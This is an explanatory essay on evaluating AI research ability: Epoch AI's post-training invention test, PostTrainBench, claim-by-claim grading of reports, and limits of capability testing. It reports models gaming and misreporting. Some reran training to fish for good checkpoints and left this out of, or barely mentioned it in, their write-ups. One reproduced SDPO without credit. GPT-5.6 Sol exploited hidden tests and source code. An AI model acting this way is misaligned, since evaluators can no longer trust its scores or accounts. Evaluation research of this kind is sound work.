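*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of whether models can invent a training method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training, and no internet access. They had to devise a new technique for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful one, and beat a strong existing technique. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

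The result can be expressed as a share of the human method's gain:

share = (model's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a score of 53.5 would be a share of 35%. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's share was also 35%. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%. For Fable 5, the figure in Owen's longer report of the same title (2026) is 2%.

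The legitimate part had to be separated out because both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a good score. If a useless method's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up. The scores could be accurate and still mislead, and Epoch AI's staff had to read the models' records to find out why.

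Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging the source, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after some experiments failed. Neither fully matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out, but describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. A test like this also becomes outdated quickly, because once a method is in the training data, Epoch AI needs a new one to test invention.

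A share of 15% doesn't mean the model has 15% of a researcher's ability. SDPO was chosen for comparison after it had succeeded, whereas most human ideas fail, and a typical researcher with the same resources might also have fallen far short of it. The share doesn't measure originality either, since GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have got its small gain by copying earlier methods. Epoch AI also set the problem, the baseline and the measure of success, which a researcher often has to choose alone. The remaining task is still hard, and the models' failure at it is evidence against the idea that a computable score is enough for AI to succeed.

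PostTrainBench tests technical skill more than invention, because an agent can succeed with well-known methods. According to Clark in *ImportAI 449*, it gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to build a complete post-training process from scratch. The agent may choose its own data and methods, but it may not train on the test questions, change the scoring software or substitute another model. Agents could do the work, though not as well as people.

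### Splitting a report into facts

A research report has no single score to improve, so evaluators divide it into smaller claims they can check. Jing describes several methods. SAFE splits a long answer into factual statements and searches for evidence on each. Other methods test whether the cited sources support the sentences that cite them, or whether the answer covers every aspect of the question. DeepResearch Bench II turns the facts and inferences in expert survey articles into a detailed rubric. It bars the system from using some of those articles, so the system has to rebuild their content from other material.

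These methods are much more useful to developers than an overall impression, because they show which statement is wrong or which source is missing. They also work for reports that reach an answer in different ways. But the check is only partly mechanical, because a program can confirm that a cited page exists, but it usually takes a person or a language model to decide whether the page supports a claim.

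Counting correct statements also ignores their importance. A report with 38 correct statements out of 40 scores 95%, even if the two wrong ones are its main conclusion and the reason for it. Weighting the statements would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Jing gives an example of a historical report in which every statement could pass. The report cites only genuine sources, and each source supports the sentence attached to it. But its central claim about what caused an event repeats another historian's view without addressing evidence in the original documents against that view. Although no single sentence is false, the reasoning from the facts to the conclusion is faulty, and a list of separate facts doesn't include that reasoning.

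A rubric could include an item such as "discusses the evidence against the main claim". That would catch this report, but only because the rubric's author had anticipated the problem. Good scholarship sometimes shows that the original question was badly posed, and a rubric based on existing articles has no item for an insight that those articles lack. Systems can also learn to look thorough. Jing cites a study in which headings, numbering and labels marked "evidence" could make a report look better organised without adding support for its claims. If developers train models on rubrics, as Yang and colleagues say they now do, the training argument will also apply to rubric scores.

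### What a failure can show

A checked success is a witness: it proves that the system can do the task in at least one set-up, provided that the checker was right and the system didn't cheat. A failure proves much less. The prompt may have been unclear, the tools unsuitable or the budget too small. If *p*(*s*) is the system's success rate in set-up *s*, its capability *C* is the highest rate that any set-up can produce, so

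*p*(*s*) ≤ *C*

for every set-up that an evaluator tries. This is why the same models broke more defences in AutoAdvExBench once they could see their results and revise their programs.

The result also depends on the number of attempts. If a system succeeds on 1% of independent attempts, an evaluator who runs 20 will see no success 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), while one who runs 300 will see at least one success about 95% of the time.

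This hardly matters to an ordinary buyer. A company that wants software to process invoices cares how well the software works in its own office, and can buy something else if it fails there. But when a test is meant to show whether a model could help someone break into a power company's computers, the relevant figure is *C*, because an attacker may find better prompts and tools than the evaluator did and needs to succeed only once. If the model fails such a test, that shows only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and budget the evaluator used.

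Evaluators can narrow the gap by doing more to draw out a model's best performance. For METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. Without this help, METR could have mistaken a refusal or an awkward set-up for a lack of ability.

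Cheating also has to be interpreted differently in these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A pass obtained this way is evidence that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, which is one of the things a test of dangerous capabilities is meant to discover, but it doesn't show that the model can write the requested program.

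Another approach is to test models on tasks much easier than the dangerous one. If a model can't do them even with good tools and many attempts, it probably can't do the dangerous task either. This argument only works while models still fail at something suitable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that such tests are becoming scarce and expensive. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. METR would have to pay specialists for 3,200 hours of work to find out how long people need for 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two people per task. The essay estimates that this would cost more than a million dollars, not counting the writing of the tasks.
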